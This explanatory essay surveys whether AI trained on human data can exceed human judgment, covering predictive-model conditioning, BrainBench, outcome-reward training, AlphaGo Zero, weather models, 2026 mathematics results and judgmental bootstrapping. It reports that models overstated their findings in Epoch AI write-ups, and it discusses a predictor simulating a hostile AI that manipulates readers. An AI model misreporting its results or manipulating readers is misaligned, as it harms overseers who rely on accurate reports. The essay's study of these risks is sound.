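If a model's output depends on the author it predicts, a user could try asking it to predict a very good one. In a 2023 interview, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction might match people but not surpass them. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, replied that one could ask a good enough model what "a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. He thought the model could probably extrapolate how such a person would behave, even if no such person exists.

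Sutskever told Patel that the insight would come from the data of regular people. He argued that to predict what people write, a model has to learn what produces it, including their thoughts, feelings and ways of doing things. It could then combine these characteristics in a person who never lived. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

In the hospital example, the model can learn to write like a specialist from the tenth of the notes that specialists wrote. To write like a doctor better than any who wrote a note, it has to extend the pattern that runs from weak doctors to strong ones. Karvonen's chess models did badly at this kind of extension, producing illegal moves and random characters when he added too much of the skill vector. But the models were tiny, and adding a vector is a crude way to elicit skill.

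In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a gifted student who practiced for 100 hours. He also said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. He didn't withdraw his 2023 argument, and he agreed that models beat the average person at language, mathematics and coding. But asking a model what a wise person would do depends on the model generalizing well beyond its data, so his later view makes that approach less promising.

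Early models also showed how a request for great work can fail. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote an article explaining that no single solution exists, which is how an article with that title would probably have continued. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, naming a research group, the model wrote a report claiming to present a full solution. The new prompt changed the predicted author, but Hubinger and colleagues couldn't tell whether the report was the model's best attempt or just more confident.

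### Why the better author might be an AI

Their main objection to the great-insight prompt is that a faithful predictor may conclude that no person wrote the brilliant text. Their example is a request for "an exceptionally strong chess game." In 1990, such a game most likely came from great human players. By 2022, a strong enough game almost certainly came from a machine, so a model asked for one should predict a machine's moves.

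By Bayes' rule, an excellent document can be more likely to come from an AI than from a person even when AIs wrote very few of the documents. Suppose AI systems wrote one million of a billion documents and people wrote the rest. If one in a million human documents and one in a hundred AI documents meet a certain standard, then about 1,000 human documents and 10,000 AI documents meet it. AI wrote only 0.1 percent of all the documents but about 91 percent of the excellent ones. Raising the standard further makes a human author even less likely.

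Hubinger and colleagues saw an early hint of this in a version of GPT-3.5, which ended an article on the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer". They note that the model's extra training could have biased it toward that answer. The argument requires only that the model give some probability to a superhuman AI existing, even if none appears in the training data.

The objection is more about safety than ability. A model that predicts an AI author might still produce excellent work, but the predicted AI could have goals hostile to people and design its work to manipulate readers. Even a mediocre guess at such an AI's writing would be dangerous, just as it would be unwise to trust a human researcher who was trying to do exactly what a hostile AI would do. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the method is then safe only if things were going well anyway, because if future AIs are likely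 to be hostile, so are the ones the model predicts.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to keep a model from predicting what an AI would write. A user could describe a world in which powerful AI is unlikely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. But the model also gives some probability to a powerful AI already existing and faking the evidence, and if humans are less likely than that to have produced the requested text, the model will still predict an AI author. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, but a hostile AI could get people to write what it wanted. Finally, users could limit themselves to less advanced work. Hubinger and colleagues think that careful prompting could raise the limit of safe requests from the work of a typical person to the best work that any conceivable group of people could do, but no further.

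That would still allow a predictor to exceed almost everyone who wrote its training data, but it would rule out the more ambitious use of Sutskever's prompt if the model is a faithful predictor. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether models are faithful predictors after reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reader reviewing Yudkowsky's post about a year later called the question of a GPT trained only to predict human text "academic", because developers were already adding other kinds of training.

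### Predicting results better than experts

Some tests avoid the question of the author by using the probabilities a model assigns. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from results sections, one of Yudkowsky's examples. Neuroscientists took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. For instance, they might change "decreases" to "increases" wherever the result appeared. The task is to pick the real abstract.

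The researchers computed each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model. It is exp(average of −log p) over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. The models averaged 81.4 percent accuracy and the 171 human experts averaged 63.4 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent. Every model beat the human average.

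The gap doesn't come only from the breadth of the models' reading. When Luo and colleagues counted only answers from the fifth of experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about each item, human accuracy rose only to 66.2 percent. The models also don't seem to have picked up on clumsy editing or remembered the papers. They did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences without the background and methods, and standard checks found no sign of memorization. A small model the researchers trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, without the test items, also beat the experts.

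The test measures only agreement with published results, some of which may not replicate. The models may also succeed without anything like an expert's understanding. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backward also excelled at BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that predictors would work differently from people.

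Models tuned for conversation did worse on BrainBench than their base versions, which had only learned to predict text. Luo and colleagues suspect that training for conversation hinders scientific inference, and warn that asking a model to state its answer may be less reliable than reading the probabilities it assigns.

Later tests mostly asked models questions in words, and their results are more mixed. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Some were multiple choice, but most required a number or an explanation. The 15 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14 and 26 percent right, while experts answering questions in their own subfields got about 20 percent.

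The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their answers to trust. They were right about 5 percent of the time on questions they thought impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80 percent of the time on those they thought most feasible. The models were right about 20 percent of the time regardless of their feasibility or confidence ratings. In BrainBench, however, the difference in perplexity between the two versions was a good indicator of whether the model was right. The two tests differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the results fit the idea that a model's probabilities can contain information that its stated answers lose.

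In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model system could predict which of two AI research ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas in language processing, the system was right 64.4 percent of the time and beat 25 human experts by a large margin. But they had trained it on 6,000 pairs of ideas with known results and let it search for papers, so its advantage may not come from text prediction alone.

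Current models predict the results of experiments better than chance without such training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 proposed changes to machine-learning programs, ran them and asked five models to predict each new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82 percent of the time about whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). With less reasoning before the answer, R² fell to 0.35. The researchers estimate that choosing the idea the model ranks highest would give about 70 percent of the gain from the best idea. They didn't test human engineers on the same ideas, so it isn't clear whether the model predicts better than a skilled person.

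The least favorable result comes from biology. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Hinks, 2026) gave models a series of published findings and asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true. Without further training, even the leading models scored about as well as a forecaster who always gives the base rate, the share of hypotheses that turn out true. They were also systematically underconfident, which can lower the score of a forecaster who knows a lot. Suppose half of the hypotheses are true, and a forecaster favors the right answer 80 percent of the time but always gives the answer she favors a probability of 55 percent. Her average squared error is 0.22, close to the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50 percent. If she said 80 percent instead of 55, it would be 0.16.

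## The case that improvement comes from checkable results

Supporters of the third position agree with Christiano that copying people leads only to human-level judgment, and they want AI systems to learn from results, such as a won game, a passed test or the place where a storm came ashore. A biopsy can show that a doctor's diagnosis was wrong but not why, so a system that learns from biopsies may not need an error model.

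### The era-of-experience argument

The best-known statement of this position is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

Silver and Sutton think that training on human data is close to its limit. Developers have used most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong system, or soon will. Human data also doesn't contain the theorems, technologies and discoveries that people haven't made yet. Silver and Sutton imagine one system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago, which explains physical events by spirits, and another trained on the thinking of 300 years ago, which uses Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton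 write that a system that never does so becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge."

The argument also covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, which goes beyond imitation but usually has an expert rate an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it limits how good the system can become, because training won't favor a strategy that the rater undervalues. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. People can supply these too, for example by eating a cake and saying whether it was good instead of rating the recipe.

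A grounded reward can still be the wrong one, as length of stay could be for a hospital system. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that combines measurements to suit the user's goal, such as heart rate, sleep and steps for someone who wants to get fitter, and that changes when the user is dissatisfied. This brings back human judgment, but the user only has to judge whether things are going well, not which exercise plan is best, and Christiano's problem remains wherever the user gets that wrong.

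Their essay is a forecast and has little evidence for open-ended tasks. They concede that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered simulations with clear rewards but did not go on to solve messier real-world problems.

### People may judge better than they produce

Shah made a milder observation in a discussion of the alignment research of 2018 and 2019. A system could learn to evaluate outcomes about as well as people do, and an agent trained on its evaluations could then produce better outcomes than people do if people are better at evaluating outcomes than at producing them, which he thought plausible.

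Suppose a doctor writes a good discharge plan 30 percent of the time, and when shown a good plan and a bad one, picks the good one 80 percent of the time. A model copies her, writes two plans for each patient and keeps the one she picks, without anyone explaining why she writes bad plans. Both plans are good 9 percent of the time and exactly one is good 42 percent of the time, so the share of good plans rises to 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.8, or about 43 percent. If training makes the model's plans as good as the ones she picked, a second round raises the share to 57 percent and a third to 72 percent.

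The procedure works only while she is right more often than wrong. If she picked the good plan only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because the bad ones sound more confident, the first round would lower the share of good plans from 30 to 26 percent. Her judgments probably also get less reliable as the plans improve and the differences between them get smaller. Shah and Silver and Sutton can therefore both be right: training on people's evaluations can take a system past what they can produce, up to the point where they can no longer tell which answer is better. (Trusting her choices over her own plans is an error model only on the broad reading of the term.)

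Robots have learned tasks that their operators could not reliably demonstrate unaided. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) asked people to remotely operate a robot to carry a plate of small tomatoes, stand a marker upright and pour wine. With ordinary controls, the operators succeeded at most once in ten tries, though they could immediately say what had gone wrong, such as the plate tilting too far. An AI coding agent then wrote "guardrails", code that blocks or adjusts risky movements, and revised them after studying recordings of each session. With the guardrails, operators succeeded 70 to 90 percent of the time. Robots trained on the recordings then succeeded without an operator 60 to 70 percent of the time, with the guardrails still running.

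This only partly supports Shah's point. Any waiter can carry a plate of tomatoes, so the obstacle was the remote control rather than human judgment. The coding agent also diagnosed the failures from the task description and the recordings, without needing the operators' diagnoses.

### Go: the clean case

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started by playing at random and learned Go from its rules alone.

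AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore possible continuations, 1,600 of them in about 0.4 seconds. This search usually finds stronger moves than the network would pick by itself. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to lower

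(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of it, π is the search's probability for each move and p is the network's. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The next search starts from the improved network and finds better moves still.

The middle term of AlphaGo Zero's loss is the same loss that a language model minimizes when it learns to imitate people. AlphaGo Zero instead learns to imitate the moves it chooses after a search, and the first term trains it to predict who actually won.

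After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm, with human games and hand-designed features added. It had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

The most informative comparison is with a second network of the same design, which the researchers trained to predict human players' moves. This network was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) puts the final gap at about 500 Elo points, which means the self-taught player would win about 95 percent of games between the two.

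| Test on professional games | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The stronger player was worse at predicting what professionals would do but better at predicting who would win. Christiano said a better system must learn where to depart from what people would do, and AlphaGo Zero learned this without any account of human error. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer variations they had not known.

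Learning from checkable results is unusually easy in Go. The goal is written in the rules, so nobody has to infer it from behavior. A computer can also simulate the game perfectly, and much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from trying out moves before choosing one. Its network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without this search and 5,185 with it. A doctor, by contrast, can't try five treatments on a patient and then go back to choose the best.

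### Hurricanes: learning from the record

Weather forecasters have decades of records but no perfect simulator. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 past storms. Experts curated the storm records, so human judgment affected the data, but the model learned to predict what storms did rather than what forecasters expected. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

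Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at a Miami television station, compares DeepMind's hurricane model with human forecasters in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Through September 6 of the 2026 season, the model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, by as much as 30 percent at five days. Its predictions of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones. The center's forecasters already use the model, but their average path errors would have been smaller if they had simply copied it.

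A hurricane forecast that swings back and forth every six hours is hard to use when officials are deciding whether to evacuate a coast, so the center gives up some accuracy for consistency. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, the DeepMind model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around. James Franklin, who used to run a branch of the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Average error is a checkable result, but it doesn't measure consistency, which is part of what makes a forecast good.

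Explicit error correction remains competitive in hurricane forecasting. Forecasters have long relied on aids that blend several models and adjust for each one's known biases. AI models beat these aids on storm paths in 2025, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), but one such aid has forecast storm strength best so far in 2026. The European weather center's AI model also learned from recorded weather, yet it underestimated storm strength so badly that long-term averages were more accurate. In August the center added a correction step, which cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 season. These corrections model machines' errors rather than people's, and forecasters can fit them easily because they can soon check each forecast against the storm.

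### How training on checkable answers works

Developers apply the same idea to language models when they train them on outcome rewards. They use problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several solutions to each problem, giving its reasoning and then an answer. The program gives a solution a score of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, usually without checking the reasoning. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in the successful solutions more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, and the process repeats.

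In the common version that Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe, the size of each adjustment depends on how a solution compares with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight solutions are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. In Christiano's terms, the checker identifies which rows of the table to change. It can do this without information about what kind of mistake the model made or whether the model learned it from people.

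A scoring program gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) contrasts this with the reward models that developers fit to reviewers' preferences, whose flaws a model can find and exploit during training. It recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible, though it acknowledges that this mostly can't be done for open-ended helpfulness. When developers have no outside answers to check against, they may have a model criticize its own work instead. Some questions, including many ethical ones, may have no outside answer.

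A weakness of the formula is that the model learns nothing from a problem when all eight solutions are wrong, because every reward then equals the average and every advantage is zero. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all eight times in more than 99 percent of groups. Training therefore has the least effect on the problems furthest beyond the model's ability, which matter most for exceeding people.

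### New ability or more reliable ability

Researchers disagree about whether this training adds ability or only makes a model more reliable at using what it learned from human text. If it adds no ability, improvement beyond human level would have to come from the text itself, as Yudkowsky and Sutskever suggested.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, the models trained on checkable answers did better than the models they started from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models overtook them in mathematics, coding and questions about images. On one benchmark, pass@128 was about 9 percentage points higher for a starting model with 32 billion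 weights than for its trained version. In another training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses could explain this, so Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to grade-school problems it rarely solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. They also found that the starting model gave high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote. They concluded that training made the model more likely to find some solutions it could already produce, but left it unable to produce others. Imitating a stronger model's reasoning, however, did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

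In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion using an artificial task. They first taught a model individual functions that transform strings of letters. One function might reverse a string and another might double each letter, so applying both to "abc" gives "ccbbaa". They then rewarded the model for correct answers on problems that combined two functions, and it learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including combinations of more than two. This skill carried over to a different task where the model had learned only the separate parts. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these gains. In a blog post on the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the result of Yue and colleagues holds only for tasks where the starting model already does well.

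The choice of what to reward seems to matter a great deal. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both, and Yuan and colleagues found the same when they rewarded only single functions. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training on single data structure operations, such as inserting an item in a list or deleting one, with training on sequences of operations. Models trained on single operations improved little on sequences, while models trained on sequences improved on both. One reason is that errors compound. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes 20 steps correctly only 36 percent of the time.

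In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or in a randomly chosen direction. They then trained each version on harder puzzles with outcome rewards. The versions that knew one method leveled off at about 50 to 60 percent correct. The version that knew both learned which to use for each puzzle and reached at least 95 percent. None of them came up with a new method.

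*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports that training produced new procedures. The researchers used a system that rewrites strings of symbols, so that they knew everything it had learned before this training and could check every step. Rewarded only for whether its final answer was right, the system learned to merge several steps into one valid shortcut and to reuse the shortcuts. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found valid shortened solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024 attempts.

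These results conflict less than they appear to. The shortcuts consist of steps the model could already perform, as do the combined functions in Yuan and colleagues' work. None of the studies shows outcome rewards creating a skill from nothing. But a combination that a model produces less than once in 1,000 attempts is new for most practical purposes, and people also make many discoveries by combining things they already know.

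Part of the gain from outcome-reward training comes from surprisingly small changes in what the model writes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 120 problems from an American mathematics competition. Outcome-reward training had raised its success rate from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They had the untrained model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This changed only about 4 percent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained one always did, recovered 35 percent. The untrained model could evidently write most of a good solution, but not make the few choices needed to reach it.

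A little imitation can help when every attempt fails. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model couldn't solve in 256 attempts or solved only after many, and fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them. They then went back to training with outcome rewards, repeating the cycle three times. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while outcome rewards alone lowered it by half a point.

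Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so they may not show what larger models learn from much longer training. The dispute also matters less when a checker is available while the model is in use. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 95 percent chance of solving it at least once in 300, and the checker can pick out the correct solution. Using old ability more reliably is then enough to produce an answer that no person has found. A hospital that gets one diagnosis and can't check it benefits only if the model itself has become more reliable.

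### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematical proofs can be checked almost perfectly. A mathematician or a model writes a proof in full detail in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies each step. The program rejects an invalid step even if every expert believes it. Silver and Sutton's main example was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated 100 million more by working with such a checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems people had already solved.

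The results of 2026 go much further. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only the year before. The models found the proof on October 18, and it had a Lean version the next day. OpenAI published both with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

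A third result contradicted what experts believed. The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and the standard fast method takes about n log n steps for n data points. Computers can also multiply n-digit integers in about n log n steps, which experts widely believed to be the best possible, as the mathematician David Harvey notes in an October 2026 comment on the new algorithm. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on October 6 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that do both in very slightly fewer steps. On November 24 OpenAI proved that, in the standard model of such computations, the Fourier transform can be done in about n times the square root of log n operations, and no fewer. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Maier, 2026) reports that a Lean proof of this also exists.

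A system that only imitated experts would have repeated their belief about multiplication. No human judgment in the training data contained these answers, and finding them didn't require a theory of why mathematicians had missed them. This refutes the claim that an AI trained on human judgment can't exceed it, if "trained on" allows for anything besides imitation. It doesn't refute Christiano's narrower claim about learning from human behavior alone.

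The results don't show how much each kind of training contributed. The models learned mathematics from human text before they learned from a checker. People also still do some of the judging. They chose which conjectures were worth proving, and someone has to confirm that the formal statement in Lean matches what mathematicians meant by the conjecture.

### When checks are expensive or slow

AI research has checkable results, since a developer can train a model with a new method and measure whether the model improves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave two models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both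 models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method.

The time and compute each check takes probably explain part of the difference from mathematics. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in three days, and a Lean checker can reject a faulty proof with little compute, but testing a new training method takes a training run. With few trials, a researcher needs good judgment about which ideas to try, and outcome rewards can't supply that judgment until they have produced a lot of data. The inflated write-ups fit this explanation too. Epoch AI could check the models' measurements, but nothing in the task checked how the models described those measurements as they wrote.

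Forecasts of world events can be checked, but only after weeks or months. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus between May and August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, and 20 points a year before that. AI has caught up quickly, but it hasn't pulled ahead as it has in Go or in predicting storm paths.

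The tie between the teams has at least two possible explanations. Models may have too little to practice on, because a developer can't generate millions of elections or wars and a model may already have read how past ones ended. Both teams may also be close to the limit of what anyone could foresee, in which case a better judge would barely score higher.

Medical results are slow to arrive and also incomplete. A hospital's records show how each patient fared under the treatment she received, but not how she would have fared under another. If surgeons operate mainly on patients strong enough to survive an operation, surgery will look better in the records than it is, and a system rewarded for matching the best recorded outcomes would recommend surgery to patients it might kill. The outcomes are facts rather than judgments, but to learn from them the system needs to know how the doctors chose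 treatments. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning treatments by chance, but it can take years to answer one question.

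## Whether human errors cancel out or are shared

A hospital that can't check its diagnoses can only train an AI on what its doctors wrote. The AI could judge better than the doctors if their mistakes are random, because random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of cases. But it would learn the errors they share as part of the pattern. Psychologists began studying this problem decades before language models existed, by fitting simple formulas to experts' decisions.

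### A formula that beats the judge it copies

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed 29 clinical psychologists' judgments of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw each patient's 11 scores on a long personality questionnaire and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, the patient seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to reproducing the ratings. He didn't use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit the formulas, so each one was only an imitation of a psychologist's judgment. Psychologists call this method judgmental bootstrapping.

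Goldberg used the actual diagnoses only to compare accuracy. He measured accuracy as a correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth.

| Who or what made the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical formula fitted to one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Formula fitted to the average ratings of all 29 | 0.33 |
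| Average ratings of all 29 | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate formula fitted to one psychologist | 0.43 |
| Best weighted sum, fitted to the actual diagnoses | 0.46 |

Each of Goldberg's formulas imitated one psychologist's judgments with a weighted sum of patients' scores. The formulas were more accurate than 86 percent of the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg fitted them to only a seventh of the patients and tested them on the others, they were still more accurate than 79 percent. The gains were small but surprising, because the psychologists believed the scores interacted in complicated ways, which a weighted sum can't represent.

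Later reviews found the same effect in many other tasks. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results from 259 tasks in which people predicted things like the weather or someone's intelligence. The average correlation with the truth was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for the formulas fitted to their judgments. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out studies in which judges received feedback on their accuracy, since people rarely get it in real life. The formula beat the judges in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. The average gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, which could be due to chance.

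### Why the formula wins

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, explains how an imitator can be more accurate than the person it imitates. It compares two weighted sums of the same pieces of information, or cues, one fitted as closely as possible to the judge's ratings and the other to the truth. Four numbers then determine the judge's accuracy.

| Symbol | Meaning | Average in Karelaia and Hogarth's 259 tasks |
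|---|---|---|
| G | Correlation between the two weighted sums (how well the judge's weights match the right ones) | 0.81 |
| Re | Correlation between the best weighted sum and the truth (how predictable the outcome is) | 0.79 |
| Rs | Correlation between the judge's weighted sum and her actual ratings (how consistent she is) | 0.80 |
| C | Correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained | 0.05 |

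The judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between her ratings and the truth, is

G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

To derive this equation, we rescale the ratings and the outcomes so that each has a standard deviation of 1. We then split each rating into the part that the judge's weighted sum predicts, which has a standard deviation of Rs, and a remainder, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − Rs²). We split the outcomes the same way, with Re in place of Rs. Fitting the sums by least squares leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with the cues, so neither weighted sum is correlated with the other side's remainder. The correlation between ratings and outcomes therefore has only two parts, with the weighted sums contributing the first term of the equation and the remainders contributing the second.

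A formula fitted to the judge is her weighted sum without the remainder. It applies her weights the same way every time, which amounts to setting Rs to 1, and its accuracy is

G × Re

Suppose a doctor has G = 0.9, Re = 0.8, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0. Her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50, and the accuracy of the formula fitted to her is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. She would beat the formula only if C exceeded about 0.50. That would mean she often had a good reason for departing from her usual weights, perhaps because she had noticed something the cues left out.

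The formula removes the doctor's inconsistency but keeps any bias that lowers G. If G is 0.9 because she gives too much weight to age, the formula does the same for every patient. With the right weights, its accuracy would be 0.8. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges have "common misconceptions" about the value of some information, a formula that simulates them will also misuse that information.

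When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, consistency rose from 0.77 for a typical psychologist to 0.89, but G rose only from 0.68 to 0.72. If each psychologist had weighted the scores wrongly in her own way, averaging should have brought G much closer to 1. The small rise suggests that most of them misjudged the same scores in the same direction. These shared errors explain why the formula for the whole group achieved 0.33, when the right weights would have achieved 0.46.

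### How little of the expert the formula needs

Goldberg thought the formula separates an expert's sound strategy from her unreliable use of it. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), tested this explanation by comparing formulas fitted to judges with formulas that had random weights. He and a colleague had generated 10,000 random formulas for each task, fixing only the direction of each cue, so that better test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favor. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the average correlations with the truth.

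| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of an ellipse, set by the experimenters | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

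The random weights did about as well as the experts' weights, and equal weights did better in every task. The formula's success therefore came less from the experts' sense of how much each cue matters than from combining the cues the same way each time. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing cues and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, but bad at combining them.

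Equal weights also improve on the experts, and they need only the experts' knowledge of which cues matter and in which direction. They require no correct answers to learn from and no explanation of why the experts weighted the cues badly. This counts against the narrow reading of the 2018 claim, that a system needs a detailed account of human bias. Someone still has to decide to trust the experts about the cues but not the weights, and on the broad reading that decision is an error model.

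Imitating experts can fail when their overall judgments are poor. According to Dawes, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But a formula fitted to survival times predicted survival from the features the doctors had recorded. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures, a formula fitted to the doctors' ratings was no more accurate than the doctors. The doctors had recorded useful information but combined it so badly that making their judgments more consistent didn't help.

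The fitted formula also benefits from leaving out details such as the time of day. Because it is a weighted sum of only 11 scores, it can't reproduce a doctor's tendency to miss things at the end of a long shift. A language model trained on the hospital's notes might learn that tendency from the time on each note. In that case, a better imitator would reproduce more of the doctor's mistakes, as Christiano argued. To get the benefit that Goldberg found, a developer would have to hide such details from the model or change how it chooses its answers.

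### Chess models that outplay their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied how the choice of answer affects whether a model can surpass the people it imitates. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model trained by imitation scores higher than every person who produced its training data.

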